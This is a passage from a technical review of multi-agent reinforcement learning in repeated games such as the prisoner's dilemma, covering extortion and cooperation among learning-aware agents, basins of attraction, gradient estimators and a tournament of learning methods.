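Let *a* again be an agent's probability of cooperating after its co-player cooperates, and *b* its probability after a defection. The extorters are stuck in mutual defection, so *b* rises first. This produces some cooperation, and *a* then starts to rise too. For two identical learners with γ close to 1, (1 − *a*)² + *b*² stays constant, as it does for naive learners that drift into defection. Here the agents move in the opposite direction, from *a* = 5/7 and *b* = 0 to *a* = 1 and *b* = 2/7, where both cooperate in every round. The difference *a* − *b* stays above 0.59, so cooperating remains worthwhile throughout.

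The table shows what two χ = 3 extorters earn per round in the long run.

| Who keeps learning | First extorter | Second extorter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Harsher extorters may not reach full cooperation. With χ = 10, each returns cooperation with a probability of only 0.57. As *b* rises, *a* − *b* falls, reaching 1/2 when the two agents cooperate in about 16% of rounds. At that point neither gains by cooperating more, so two identical learners would stop there. In this simple model, identical extorters reach full cooperation only if χ is below about 4.6.

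Meulemans and colleagues tested this with memory-one agents and exact gradients. They first trained agents to extort naive learners, then paired the extorters with each other and let them keep learning. Their policies became cooperative. The same happened when an extorter trained against a copy of itself.

The extorters did not need a special learning rule for this second stage. A memory-one agent plays the same policy in every episode of a series, so two such agents can't influence each other's learning within the series. The shaping gradient between them is therefore the same as the ordinary gradient, which usually leads two naive learners to defect. The extorters learned to cooperate instead because their starting policies were different from those of naive learners. Extorters have already learned to reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile, which two random agents rarely both do.

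Results from Lee and colleagues suggest the second stage of training is essential. They paired each of nine learning methods with a copy of itself in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS, which had trained only against naive learners, came second to last, just below the naive learners. They also trained M-FOS with the schedule its inventors had used for self-play, which starts with naive learners and gradually replaces them with another M-FOS agent. These agents averaged 2.99 points per round in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, although each had trained only on its own reward.

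Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, also exploited naive learners, and it cooperated with copies of itself in 99.8% of rounds by the end of a series. This cooperation is weaker evidence about self-interested agents because, when two copies met in training, each received the average of their rewards, which gave them a direct reason to cooperate.

### Why the pool needs naive learners

Agents can learn extortion and cooperation at the same time if they train in a mixed pool of naive learners and learning-aware agents. In the exact-gradient experiments, Meulemans and colleagues updated each learning-aware agent with a weighted average of two gradients. The shaping gradient against naive learners leads away from defection and towards extortion, and the ordinary gradient against another learning-aware agent leads from extortion to cooperation.

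Across 32 seeds, agents learned to cooperate with each other in pools that mixed learning-aware agents with naive learners, but pools of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. Without naive learners, the agents have only the ordinary gradient, which doesn't account for how reciprocity could make a co-player more cooperative.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium between two learning-aware agents, but not in a pool that also includes naive learners. As described earlier, a permanent defector would gain against naive learners by sometimes returning their cooperation. This change doesn't lower its payoff against another permanent defector, which never offers any cooperation to return. The gradient therefore points away from permanent defection whenever the pool contains any naive learners.

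Meulemans and colleagues checked this in eight runs that started close to permanent defection, with cooperation probabilities of about 1%. The agents quickly learned to shape naive learners. They took longer to learn to open with cooperation, because a cooperative first move does not reward a naive learner for anything it has done. Once both agents had learned to return cooperation, opening with it increased their rewards when they played each other. They then switched fairly abruptly to full cooperation.

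Strict tit for tat is not an equilibrium of the mixed pool either. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so small changes in how they respond to a defection don't affect what they earn from each other. But naive learners do defect, and an agent's responses affect how quickly they learn to cooperate. In eight runs that started from tit for tat, the agents moved to policies that shaped naive learners faster, and they still cooperated fully with each other.

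A memory-one agent has to treat all its co-players alike, which limits how much it can extort. To cooperate fully with another agent, it must always cooperate after mutual cooperation. A χ = 3 extorter instead defects two times in seven after mutual cooperation, which is how it keeps a larger share than a co-player that always cooperates. A memory-one agent therefore can't cooperate fully with one co-player and also extort another that always cooperates.

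Agents with recurrent networks can move from extortion to cooperation because they can work out from the history of play what kind of co-player they face. Meulemans and colleagues trained four such agents on sampled games, with naive learners as co-players 75% of the time and other learning-aware agents the rest, without telling the four which kind they faced. Across five seeds, the agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the agents stopped cooperating.

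These agents could also get a different kind of learner to cooperate. Agents trained with the M-FOS learning rule ended up defecting against each other in the same kind of mixed pool. When their learning-aware co-players instead used COALA-PG, the rule Meulemans and colleagues derived, both sides earned about 0.85 per round on average.

Lee and colleagues only partly reproduced the recurrent-network result. They had to rebuild COALA-PG from its description because its code has not been released. Their version learned to extort naive learners even faster than the original, but it did not learn to cooperate in the mixed pool. It scored 0.035 on a measure of recovered cooperation, below the pass mark of 0.5 they had set. A further attempt with the original number of optimiser steps also failed. An unnoticed difference between the two versions could explain the failure, so it does not refute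 the original result, but it leaves the evidence from recurrent networks less secure than the evidence from exact gradients.

### Why LOLA agents cooperate only with a short look-ahead

Pairs of LOLA agents can learn to cooperate without any naive learners in the pool. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this happens because LOLA starts its simulated learning steps from the co-player's current policy.

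When two LOLA agents train together, each simulates learning steps from the current policy of a co-player that is also learning to extort. After one or two simulated steps, that policy has changed little, so the agent's update reflects both what it could gain by shaping a learner and what it would earn against an extorter. After 20 steps, the simulated co-player may already have given in to extortion, even though the real one has not. The update then pushes the agent mostly toward extortion and gives it little reason to cooperate with its actual co-player.

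Experiments with 64 seeds support this account. Agents trained with few look-ahead steps cooperated, while those trained with many earned little because they tried to extort each other. They had not simply learned always to defect, since the policy that extorted a new naive learner in the earlier test by Meulemans and colleagues came from this training with 20 look-ahead steps.

Adding the ordinary gradient, which pushes an agent to cooperate when it faces an extorter, made cooperation more likely again. The table gives the ordinary gradient's weight in the combined update, and the LOLA gradient makes up the rest.

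| Look-ahead steps | Weight of the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 60% |

The weights rise with the number of look-ahead steps, as expected if the explanation is right. But Meulemans and colleagues set the weights separately for each look-ahead, and smaller ones might also have worked.

### Mutual extortion within an episode

Weis and colleagues tested whether the same process works when agents adapt in context. They took PPI agents that had learned to extort a frozen in-context learner, paired them with each other, and continued training them.

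During an episode, each agent's attempt at extortion makes the other more cooperative, because both adapt to the history so far. Between episodes, training reinforces the cooperative moves that led to higher rewards. Across ten seeds, cooperation rose both within episodes and over the course of training, but some pairs of A2C exploiters returned to defection after an early rise in cooperation.

In the mixed pool, where agents played half their episodes against random fixed policies, no agent started as an extorter. Weis and colleagues argue that the agents learn to adapt in context by playing against the fixed policies, and then extort each other into cooperation.

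They also ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of the set-up to see whether the result depends on it. In one, they labelled each co-player at the start of the episode. The label was the logarithms of the cooperation and defection probabilities for a fixed policy, or a row of zeros for a learning agent. In the other, they removed the fixed policies from the pool.

| Training set-up | Co-players | Label | Result between learning agents |
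|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | Fixed policies and learning agents | None | Cooperation |
| Mixed pool with labels | Fixed policies and learning agents | Fixed policy's probabilities, or zeros | Mutual defection |
| No fixed policies | One other learning agent | None | Mutual defection |

The results were the same for PPI and A2C, with ten seeds in each setting.

### Is extortion really the cause?

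The agents might have learned to cooperate without ever learning to extort. Some of the random fixed policies reward cooperation. Among those that react only to the agent's last move, about one in eight do so strongly enough to make cooperating worthwhile. To do well against these policies, an agent has to learn to cooperate with co-players that return its cooperation. If it can't tell them from learning agents, it may treat both the same way. Two agents that had learned to reciprocate in this way could then cooperate with each other.

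In the experiment with labels, agents met the same responsive fixed policies just as often, but they still defected on each other. This shows that playing against such policies is not enough by itself to produce cooperation, and that the mixed-pool result depends on agents not being told whom they face.

But both explanations predict this result. If extortion is the cause, the labels prevent it because an agent that knows its co-player's policy from the start does not need to adapt in context. If reciprocity is the cause, the labels let agents learn one way of playing against fixed policies and another against learning agents, so the reciprocity does not carry over. The labels also changed two things at once, since they revealed each co-player's type and the exact policy of every fixed co-player.

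Removing the fixed policies doesn't separate the explanations either, since it takes away both the need to adapt and the chance to learn reciprocity. For PPI, this ablation is further complicated because Weis and colleagues also replaced the network's usual pretraining games with purely random sequences of moves, in which a player's moves don't affect what the other does later. A network that learns this correctly will predict that cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting.

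PPI keeps its old games, so the random sequences still made up about a quarter of the training data at the end. The PPI agents may therefore have defected partly because of their pretraining. The A2C agents had no pretraining and also ended in defection, so their result is clearer evidence that the fixed policies matter.

The exact-gradient experiments support the extortion explanation better because their pools contained no fixed policies. The naive learners started from random policies, which on average do not reward cooperation. If they had never learned, an agent that always defected would not have gained, on average, by changing. The agent gained from returning cooperation only because doing so affected what the naive learners learned next.

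The A2C exploiters also provide some support, because they moved towards cooperation when paired even though they had never played a fixed memory-one policy. They had started from random weights and trained only against one frozen learner. The PPI extorters are less useful for this comparison because their pretraining included games between responsive policies.

Reciprocity learned from fixed policies also doesn't automatically produce cooperation between two learning agents. For example, suppose two of the counting agents described earlier, which estimate how often a co-player cooperates after they cooperate and after they defect, test each other by cooperating three times and then defecting twice. By round 6, each has seen two cooperative responses to its three cooperative moves and a defection after its first defection, so it estimates the two probabilities as 0.6 and 0.33. The difference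 of 0.27 is well below the 0.505 needed to make cooperation worthwhile, so both go back to defecting. Each would have looked more responsive if it had reacted to the other's moves instead of following a fixed test. Agents learn to react this way when they learn to extort.

This shows that mutual extortion can produce cooperation, but not that it did so in the mixed pool of Weis and colleagues. One could test this by freezing the weights of two agents trained only against fixed policies and letting them play each other. If they cooperated straight away, reciprocity alone would be a sufficient explanation. If they defected, and cooperated only after training together, extortion would become a more likely explanation.

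PPI agents might also cooperate for a third reason, which comes from the theory behind the method. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers two identical copies of an agent that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In standard game theory, each copy should defect, because neither copy's choice affects the other's. But an agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. It then expects its copy to cooperate if it does, and mutual cooperation gives each a higher reward than mutual defection. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory.

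A PPI network predicts both players' moves, so it could learn a correlation of this kind. With these payoffs, cooperating would look worthwhile even in a single round if the network predicted that the co-player was more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the agent cooperated than when it defected. However, A2C agents do not choose their moves from such predictions, and they also cooperated in the mixed pool. The labelled PPI agents could tell when they were facing another learning agent, but they still defected. Self-prediction was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation in these experiments, though it may have helped the PPI agents.

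### Who gets cooperation

None of these agents learned to cooperate with everyone. They still exploited naive learners and mostly defected against unresponsive fixed policies. A random fixed policy loses 0.5 per round on average against permanent defection.

Even a learning-aware co-player may not get a fair share if it learns much faster than the agent it faces. Meulemans and colleagues expect their agents to extort LOLA agents just as they extort naive learners. A LOLA agent learns as fast as a naive learner, so it would finish learning within one series of episodes. Their agent would meet a new LOLA agent in each series and could learn over many series how to shape its learning. The LOLA agent would never observe their agent's much slower updates.

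## Why do runs that differ only in the random seed end differently?

A repeated game can have several stable outcomes, and the random seed can determine which one a pair of agents reaches. The seed fixes the agents' initial weights and every move they sample, so it affects both where learning starts and how it proceeds.

Weis and colleagues trained pairs of A2C exploiters with five seeds, and some pairs moved towards cooperation and then fell back to defection. In the mixed pool, A2C agents settled on cooperation across ten seeds.

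This suggests that cooperation is more stable in the mixed pool, possibly because the fixed policies there keep defecting. When two agents always cooperate with each other, random updates can make either one more forgiving without lowering its reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, once an agent forgives more than 49.5% of defections, its co-player has no reason to cooperate, even if the agent always returns cooperation. In the mixed pool, an agent this forgiving would lose reward against many of the fixed policies, so training would make it less forgiving.

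The mixed-pool experiment also used twice the learning rate of the other experiment and ten times the bonus for keeping the policy random. A larger bonus makes agents defect occasionally, so they keep learning what follows a defection. Training the paired exploiters with the mixed-pool settings could separate these explanations.

### Basins of attraction

An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that outcome. In the earlier model of two identical learners with γ close to 1, for example, *a* and *b* are the probabilities of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and after it defects. Learning raises both probabilities when *a* − *b* is above 1/2 and lowers them when it is below.

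If *a* and *b* start at random values between 0 and 1, about 80% of starting policies lead to permanent defection and 11% to full cooperation. With the rest, the agents end up cooperating in fewer than half of the rounds.

Near a boundary between basins, a small change in the starting policy can have a large effect. Two agents that start with *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.33 learn to cooperate in every round. If *b* starts at 0.37 instead, they end up cooperating in only 24% of rounds. Agents that learn from sampled games can also cross a boundary during training, because chance affects each update.

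Most convergence proofs apply only close to an equilibrium. In *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved that policy gradient methods very probably converge to an equilibrium if they start near enough to it and the agents' combined update points back towards it from every nearby point. If a game has several such equilibria, the proof does not establish which one the agents will reach from further away.

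Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, studied a wider range of learning methods, including Q-learning and gradient learning. They proved that the payoffs agents can learn to reach closely match those the folk theorem allows, which range from mutual defection to full cooperation. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* that this result does not show how large each basin of attraction is, and so how likely each outcome is.

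The outcome with the largest basin is not always the best one. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) modelled evolving populations in which two players follow a sequence of moves and start again whenever their moves differ. A stable sequence that ends in cooperation must begin with rounds of mutual defection, which lower the payoff from starting again. Populations tended to settle on sequences with more of these rounds than necessary because those sequences had larger basins.

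### Steering more runs into cooperation

In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding two terms to the ordinary policy gradient could bring more runs into the cooperative basin. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for how that policy affects the co-player's later updates. The peer-learning term is much like the extra term in LOLA, but it covers several updates.

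They tested these terms in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Hunting together and hunting separately are both equilibria, even in a single round.

The table shows the percentage of runs that reached cooperation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each figure comes from 100 runs. Shcherbinin and colleagues used the same seeds for every method, so differences between methods do not come from different starting policies.

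| Update rule | Stag Hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% (19–36%) | 8% (4–15%) |
| With own-learning term | 27% (19–36%) | 8% (4–15%) |
| With peer-learning term | 42% (33–52%) | 32% (24–42%) |
| With both terms | 42% (33–52%) | 37% (28–47%) |

Only the peer-learning term made a clear difference. At an equilibrium, an agent can't gain by changing its own policy, so the ordinary gradient and the own-learning term are both zero. But the agent would gain if its co-player became more cooperative, so the peer-learning term can still change the agent's policy.

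In Stag Hunt, each policy is a single probability, so every pair of starting policies is a point in a square. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested a grid of 441 points. The cooperative basin covered 27.0% of them with the ordinary gradient and 42.6% with both extra terms. The points gained lay mostly along the boundary between the two basins. At 72 points, most runs failed with the ordinary gradient but at least half succeeded with both extra terms, and no point changed the other way. Taking larger steps along the ordinary gradient did not have this effect.

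The peer-learning term can still be active at an equilibrium, which can make the agents settle slightly away from it, on policies from which each could gain by changing alone. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore switch the term off once the agents should be in the cooperative basin. The ordinary gradient then takes them the rest of the way, and the proof by Giannou and colleagues applies again. In 80 Stag Hunt runs, 42.5% reached cooperation when the term was later switched off and 41.25% when it stayed on, so the experiment showed no detectable harm or practical benefit from switching it off.

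The timing matters because agents still outside the cooperative basin when the term is switched off may go on to defect. Even with both terms, 63% of the prisoner's dilemma runs did not reach cooperation. When Shcherbinin and colleagues used neural networks in another version of the game, all 25 runs of every method they tested ended in mutual defection.

### How slower updates change the odds

How fast agents update their policies can also change the size of the basins without changing the equilibria. Martucci and colleagues analysed this for agents that learn the value of each move and distinguish only whether or not both players cooperated in the previous round. Grim trigger here means cooperating only if both did. The agents choose a random move with probability ε, so they can sometimes return to cooperation after a defection.

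Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, but grim trigger on both sides is one only if the agents care enough about future rewards and don't explore too much. With the payoffs used here, the condition in Martucci and colleagues becomes

**γ > 2 / ((1 − ε)(4 − ε))**

Without exploration, this gives the familiar threshold of 1/2 for γ. At ε = 0.2, γ has to be above 0.66, and at γ = 0.96, ε has to be below 0.42. Some games also have an upper limit on γ, above which cooperating is the better choice even after a defection. With these payoffs, that limit is above 1, so it never applies.

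After each batch of rounds, an agent moves its stored values a fraction α of the way towards its new estimates. If α is 1, it switches to its new best reply immediately, and a quarter of random starts lead to grim trigger whenever both equilibria exist. Martucci and colleagues proved that for smaller α, the share of starts that lead to grim trigger is between 1/16 and 3/4. The share is at least 1/16 because there are 16 possible pairs of policies, and agents that both start with grim trigger always keep playing it.

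To see why α matters, suppose one agent always defects and the other plays grim trigger. The defector's best reply is to switch to grim trigger, and the other agent's is to switch to always defecting. The outcome depends on which agent switches first. If α is 1, each is equally likely to be first. If α is small, each agent's preference between the two moves changes gradually, and the agent with more to gain from switching tends to switch first.

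With γ = 0.96, ε = 0.1 and the payoffs used here, the defector would gain about 5 by cooperating after mutual cooperation, while the grim-trigger player would gain 1 by defecting. If the strengths of their initial preferences are drawn uniformly from the same range, the pair ends up playing grim trigger about 90% of the time. At γ = 0.6, the defector would gain only about 0.12, and the pair ends up playing grim trigger only 6% of the time. Slower updating therefore favours whichever equilibrium the agents have the stronger incentive to join.

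In one game that Martucci and colleagues simulated, reducing α from 1 to 0.01 raised the share of starts that led to grim trigger from 25% to about 60%. These simulations gave the agents exact values, as if each batch contained unlimited data.

### When noise helps cooperation

Agents that learn from a limited number of rounds make estimation errors that can help them cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, compared value-learning agents with and without these errors. In their games, the reward for defecting against a cooperator was 1.25 or 1.5 instead of 2, low enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium. The discount factor was 0.99.

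| How the agents learned | Runs that reached win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Exact values, switching immediately to the best reply | At most 1.6% |
| Exact values, gradual updates and little exploration | Up to 40–50% |
| Estimates from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds | Over 80% |

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that estimation errors occasionally push agents out of an equilibrium, and that win-stay, lose-shift is harder to leave than the other equilibria. Consistent with this, the share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift kept rising during learning, while the shares in permanent defection and grim trigger rose at first and then mostly fell. Noise from exploration helped less, because agents that explored too much cooperated less.

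If agents never stop exploring, they may never settle permanently on any outcome. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measured how much time agents spent in each outcome. An agent leaves an equilibrium when errors reverse the order of the values it has stored for its two moves. This is most likely in the situation where those values are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer compared the smallest gap between the values in each equilibrium to predict whether agents would spend more time in cooperation or defection.

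The rule agreed well with simulations across thousands of games and settings, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and giving the same answer every time scores at most 0.5. With the payoffs used here, the rule always predicts mostly defection, because cooperation would need a discount factor of at least 2, and a discount factor can't exceed 1.

Meylahn and Schäfer expect that, with a small enough learning rate, runs with the same settings will eventually spend the same share of their time in each outcome. That can take a very long time, so two runs that end differently may be at different stages of the same process. After 200 million simulated rounds, the results for some settings with slow learning and little exploration still depended on the agents' initial values.

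Noise may affect policy-gradient agents differently. Their exploration fades as they settle on defection, so they are less likely to leave it by chance. In the paired A2C exploiters, the late changes were from cooperation to defection.

Noise can still help policy-gradient agents if they can change partners. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 agents, each with a single probability of cooperating. Under one rule they tested, two agents stay together for the next round only if both just cooperated. Otherwise, the learning agent gets a new random partner.

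In an episode of two rounds, the average incentive to cooperate is

**bV − 2c**

where *b* is the benefit of a partner's cooperation, *c* is the cost of cooperating, and *V* is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. Cooperating costs *c* in each of the two rounds. In return, cooperating in the first round lets an agent keep a partner that has just cooperated. Such a partner is more cooperative than average, but only if the agents in the population differ. If they are all the same, *V* is 0 and they learn to defect.

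Russell and colleagues used a benefit of 3 and a cost of 0.1, so the variance had to be above 0.067 for the formula to be positive. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the formula is always negative because the variance can't exceed 0.25. Longer episodes still give more reason to cooperate.

Random learning errors can make agents' policies diverge. When every agent started with a cooperation probability of 0.5, a higher learning rate made the policies diverge faster, because each episode had a larger effect. A group of cooperators then formed. In the long run, agents tended to either almost always cooperate or almost always defect.

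### How many seeds are enough?

An experiment with only a few seeds can easily miss a common failure. If 20% of runs collapse into defection, the chance that *n* independent runs all avoid it is 0.8ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the highest collapse rate at which a set of runs would have at least a 5% chance of showing no collapse.

| Runs | Chance of no collapse if the true rate is 20% | Highest rate still plausible after no collapse |
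|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | Below 0.1% | 3% |

Even if all ten A2C runs in the mixed pool cooperated, about one run in four could still collapse in a larger experiment. The difference between the mixed pool and the paired exploiters could also be partly due to chance. If two of the five pairs and none of the ten mixed-pool runs collapsed, but the set-up made no difference, both collapses would fall among the pairs about 10% of the time. With three collapses, all three would fall among the pairs about 2% of the time.

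Choosing training settings by their results can make those results look more reliable than they are. Weis and colleagues tried various settings for each A2C experiment and reported the best. Suppose someone tries ten settings with five seeds each, and every run has a 20% chance of collapsing, whatever the setting. The chance that at least one setting shows no collapse is 98%. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds would remove this bias.

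An average can also hide how individual runs ended. If eight runs end with a cooperation rate of 1 and two with a rate of 0, the average is 0.8, but no run ended near it. Ten runs that each had a cooperation rate of 0.8 would have the same average. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, since it is about 0.4 in the first and 0 in the second. But in the first case, error bars of one standard deviation would run from 0.4 to 1.2, which goes above the highest possible rate and still leaves out the two runs at 0. Plotting every run separately avoids this problem.

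Shcherbinin and colleagues found an even more extreme case when they tested their methods on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks work together to make soup. Over 25 runs, agents with the peer-learning term had the highest average score, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary PPO. But one of those runs scored 117, and the other 24 averaged less than 0.1. Four PPO runs scored at least 3, so PPO learned the task more often despite its lower average. The median score was 0 for both methods.

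## How much does the training method decide the outcome?

The way an agent estimates its gradient can determine whether training ends in cooperation or mutual defection, even when the network, the training pool and the settings stay the same. But the estimator that leads to cooperation in a mixed pool leads to defection when the pool has no naive learners. The outcome also depends on whose reward an agent maximises and on how researchers choose its settings.

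### The same agents with different gradients

Meulemans and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison by training the same recurrent network in the same mixed pool with different gradient estimators. Their naive learners update on batches of 16 parallel games, so an agent's move affects the rest of the current episode only in the game where it was made, but it affects later episodes in all 16 games.

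To derive COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), they treated the 16 games and the learner's updates as a single environment. The ordinary policy gradient then credits each move with all the reward that follows it, averaged over the 16 games. Some of that reward can't depend on the move, because the games affect each other only through the learner's updates. Leaving out what the other 15 games earn in the rest of the current episode gives

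**∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(move) · ( C/16 + (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₆)/16 ) ]**

The sum covers every move in every game. For each move, *C* is the agent's reward from the rest of the current episode in that game, and L₁ to L₁₆ are its rewards from all later episodes in each game.

This estimate is correct on average and requires no access to the learner's parameters or learning rule. The proof treats the naive learner as part of the environment, which works because its learning rule never changes. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this approach is incorrect when every agent is changing at once. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about how two learning-aware agents will end up treating each other.

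Meulemans and colleagues compared COALA-PG with the estimator used in M-FOS and a "batch-unaware" estimator that handles each of the 16 games separately. The table shows how much weight each estimator gives to the reward that follows a move.

| Estimator | Rest of the current episode | Later episodes |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | 1/16 of the reward in the same game | Average reward over all 16 games |
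| M-FOS | Full reward in the same game | Average reward over all 16 games |
| Batch-unaware | 1/16 of the reward in the same game | 1/16 of the reward in the same game |

Suppose the agent cooperates once in one game, lowering its payoff by 1 in that episode. If it did the same in all 16 games, the learner's update would raise its payoff by a total of 4 over the later episodes of each game. A single game contributes only a sixteenth of the update, so the agent gains 0.25 in each game, or 4 across all 16, which outweighs the loss of 1.

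COALA-PG gives this move an average weight of −1/16 + 0.25, or about 0.19, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. M-FOS gives it −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, and the batch-unaware estimator gives it a sixteenth of that, about −0.05, so both make the agent less likely to cooperate. They count the current episode 16 times too heavily compared with the learner's response, so they would make cooperation more likely only if the later gain were above 16, instead of above 1 as with COALA-PG.

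Of the three estimators in the table, only COALA-PG led learning-aware agents to cooperate with each other over five seeds. The other two led to mutual defection. A version of LOLA also led to cooperation, but it needs the learner's parameters.

When two learning-aware agents met, all three estimators in the table reduced to the ordinary policy gradient, because no shared learner connected the parallel games. The estimators differed only in the 75% of episodes that agents played against naive learners. That difference still changed how the learning-aware agents treated each other, as expected if shaping naive learners leads agents out of mutual defection. The result also fits the earlier finding that M-FOS agents cooperated when their learning-aware co-players used COALA-PG.

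Meulemans and colleagues searched the same 24 combinations of settings for each method and selected identical settings for all of them, so tuning does not explain the difference. They ran only five seeds per method, but the difference is large. If all five COALA-PG runs cooperated and all five M-FOS runs defected, a split in this direction would happen by chance only once in 252 times.

M-FOS failed here with one particular way of estimating its gradient. Lu and colleagues had not described how to handle a learner's batch, so Meulemans and colleagues took the formula from the released code and applied it to their own network. In their original prisoner's dilemma experiments, Lu and colleagues used exact returns, and M-FOS agents could cooperate. All the estimators in the table would be identical with a batch of one game, so if the weighting caused the failure, M-FOS should do better with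 smaller batches.

### Does the pool matter more than the estimator?

Several experiments changed one part of the training and kept most of the rest.

| Source | What changed | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues | COALA-PG or M-FOS estimator | Cooperation with COALA-PG, defection with M-FOS |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Pool with or without naive learners | Cooperation with them, defection without |
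| Weis and colleagues | A2C or PPI | Cooperation with both |
| Weis and colleagues | Pool with or without fixed policies | Cooperation with them, defection without |
| Lee and colleagues | M-FOS trained only on naive learners, or moved gradually to self-play | Cooperation only after self-play |

The choice of co-players changed the outcome in all three sets of experiments. The learning method changed it when co-players learned between episodes, but not when they adapted in context. This fits the earlier point that the ordinary policy gradient is enough against an in-context learner. But Weis and colleagues compared only two methods in one game, and other methods might fail in their pool.

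### A tournament between learning methods

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues published a tournament in which nine methods played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against each other, instead of only against copies of themselves or naive learners. Each pair played series of 50 episodes of 20 rounds, and a method's score was its average reward per round against the other eight.

The entrants did not have the same information:

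| Entrant | How it works | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | A trained network adjusts the policy after each episode | Its own policy and payoffs, and the moves in the last episode |
| M-FOS | A trained network chooses the next policy | Both players' policies |
| M-FOS-H | A version of M-FOS that uses the history of play | Its own policy and the moves in the last episode |
| SHAPER | A recurrent network trained with an evolutionary algorithm | Every round so far |
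| COALA-PG (rebuilt) | A recurrent network trained with a policy gradient | Every round so far |
| LOLA-OM | LOLA with an estimate of the co-player's policy | The moves in the last episode and both players' payoffs |
| POLA-OM | Like LOLA-OM, but with a limit on how far each update changes behaviour | The same as LOLA-OM |
| Reciprocator | Adds a reward tied to the co-player's returns | The co-player's policy and payoffs, plus 2,048 practice games per update |
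| Naive learner | Follows its own exact gradient | The co-player's policy |

Some of them also played other games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. In this version of Stag Hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt a stag together. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. In Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, the other player loses 2.

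The next table shows average rewards per round, or per step in Coin Game, with ranks in brackets. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

| Entrant | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 (1) | 1.52 (3) | 3.42 (5) | 0.05 (3) |
| LOLA-OM | 1.96 (2) | 1.49 (4) | 3.55 (4) | – |
| SHAPER | 1.94 (3) | 1.35 (5) | 3.58 (3) | 0.33 (1) |
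| M-FOS | 1.91 (4) | 1.34 (7) | 3.67 (1) | 0.19 (2) |
| POLA-OM | 1.79 (5) | 1.34 (6) | 3.60 (2) | – |
| M-FOS-H | 1.73 (6) | – | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 (7) | 1.56 (1) | 2.76 (7) | −0.56 (5) |
| Naive learner | 1.64 (8) | 1.53 (2) | 3.34 (6) | −0.29 (4) |
| COALA-PG (rebuilt) | 1.54 (9) | – | – | – |

No method did best in every game. Only DUOS, SHAPER, M-FOS and the naive learner played both these four games and a fifth, the zero-sum game of matching pennies. Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores in each game from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. On that scale, DUOS averaged 0.82, SHAPER 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and the naive learner 0.39.

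DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings, because the score counts a method's own reward and not its margin over the co-player. Against SHAPER, for example, M-FOS won by 1.42 to 1.35 and DUOS lost by 1.93 to 2.13, but DUOS earned about 0.5 more per round than M-FOS did.

DUOS also scored 3.96 against the naive learner, more than any other entrant. Without those games, it would still lead the runner-up, LOLA-OM, with an average of about 1.93 to LOLA-OM's 1.83. Even the winning score is well below the 3 per round that mutual cooperation yields.

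In Stag Hunt, DUOS outscored its co-player in all six pairings but came fifth overall. A player can outscore its co-player in that game only by hunting hare while the co-player hunts stag, and so gives up the higher payoff from hunting stag together. In both Stag Hunt and Chicken, DUOS used the learning rule it had acquired in the prisoner's dilemma. When Lee and colleagues left SHAPER out of the tournament, training DUOS on Stag Hunt itself moved it from fourth place to second.

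In Coin Game, the DUOS network could only rescale the steps of an ordinary policy gradient, and it learned to leave them almost unchanged. DUOS therefore played as an ordinary policy-gradient learner, so its third place in that game is not evidence about shaping.

### Why some methods crash in Chicken

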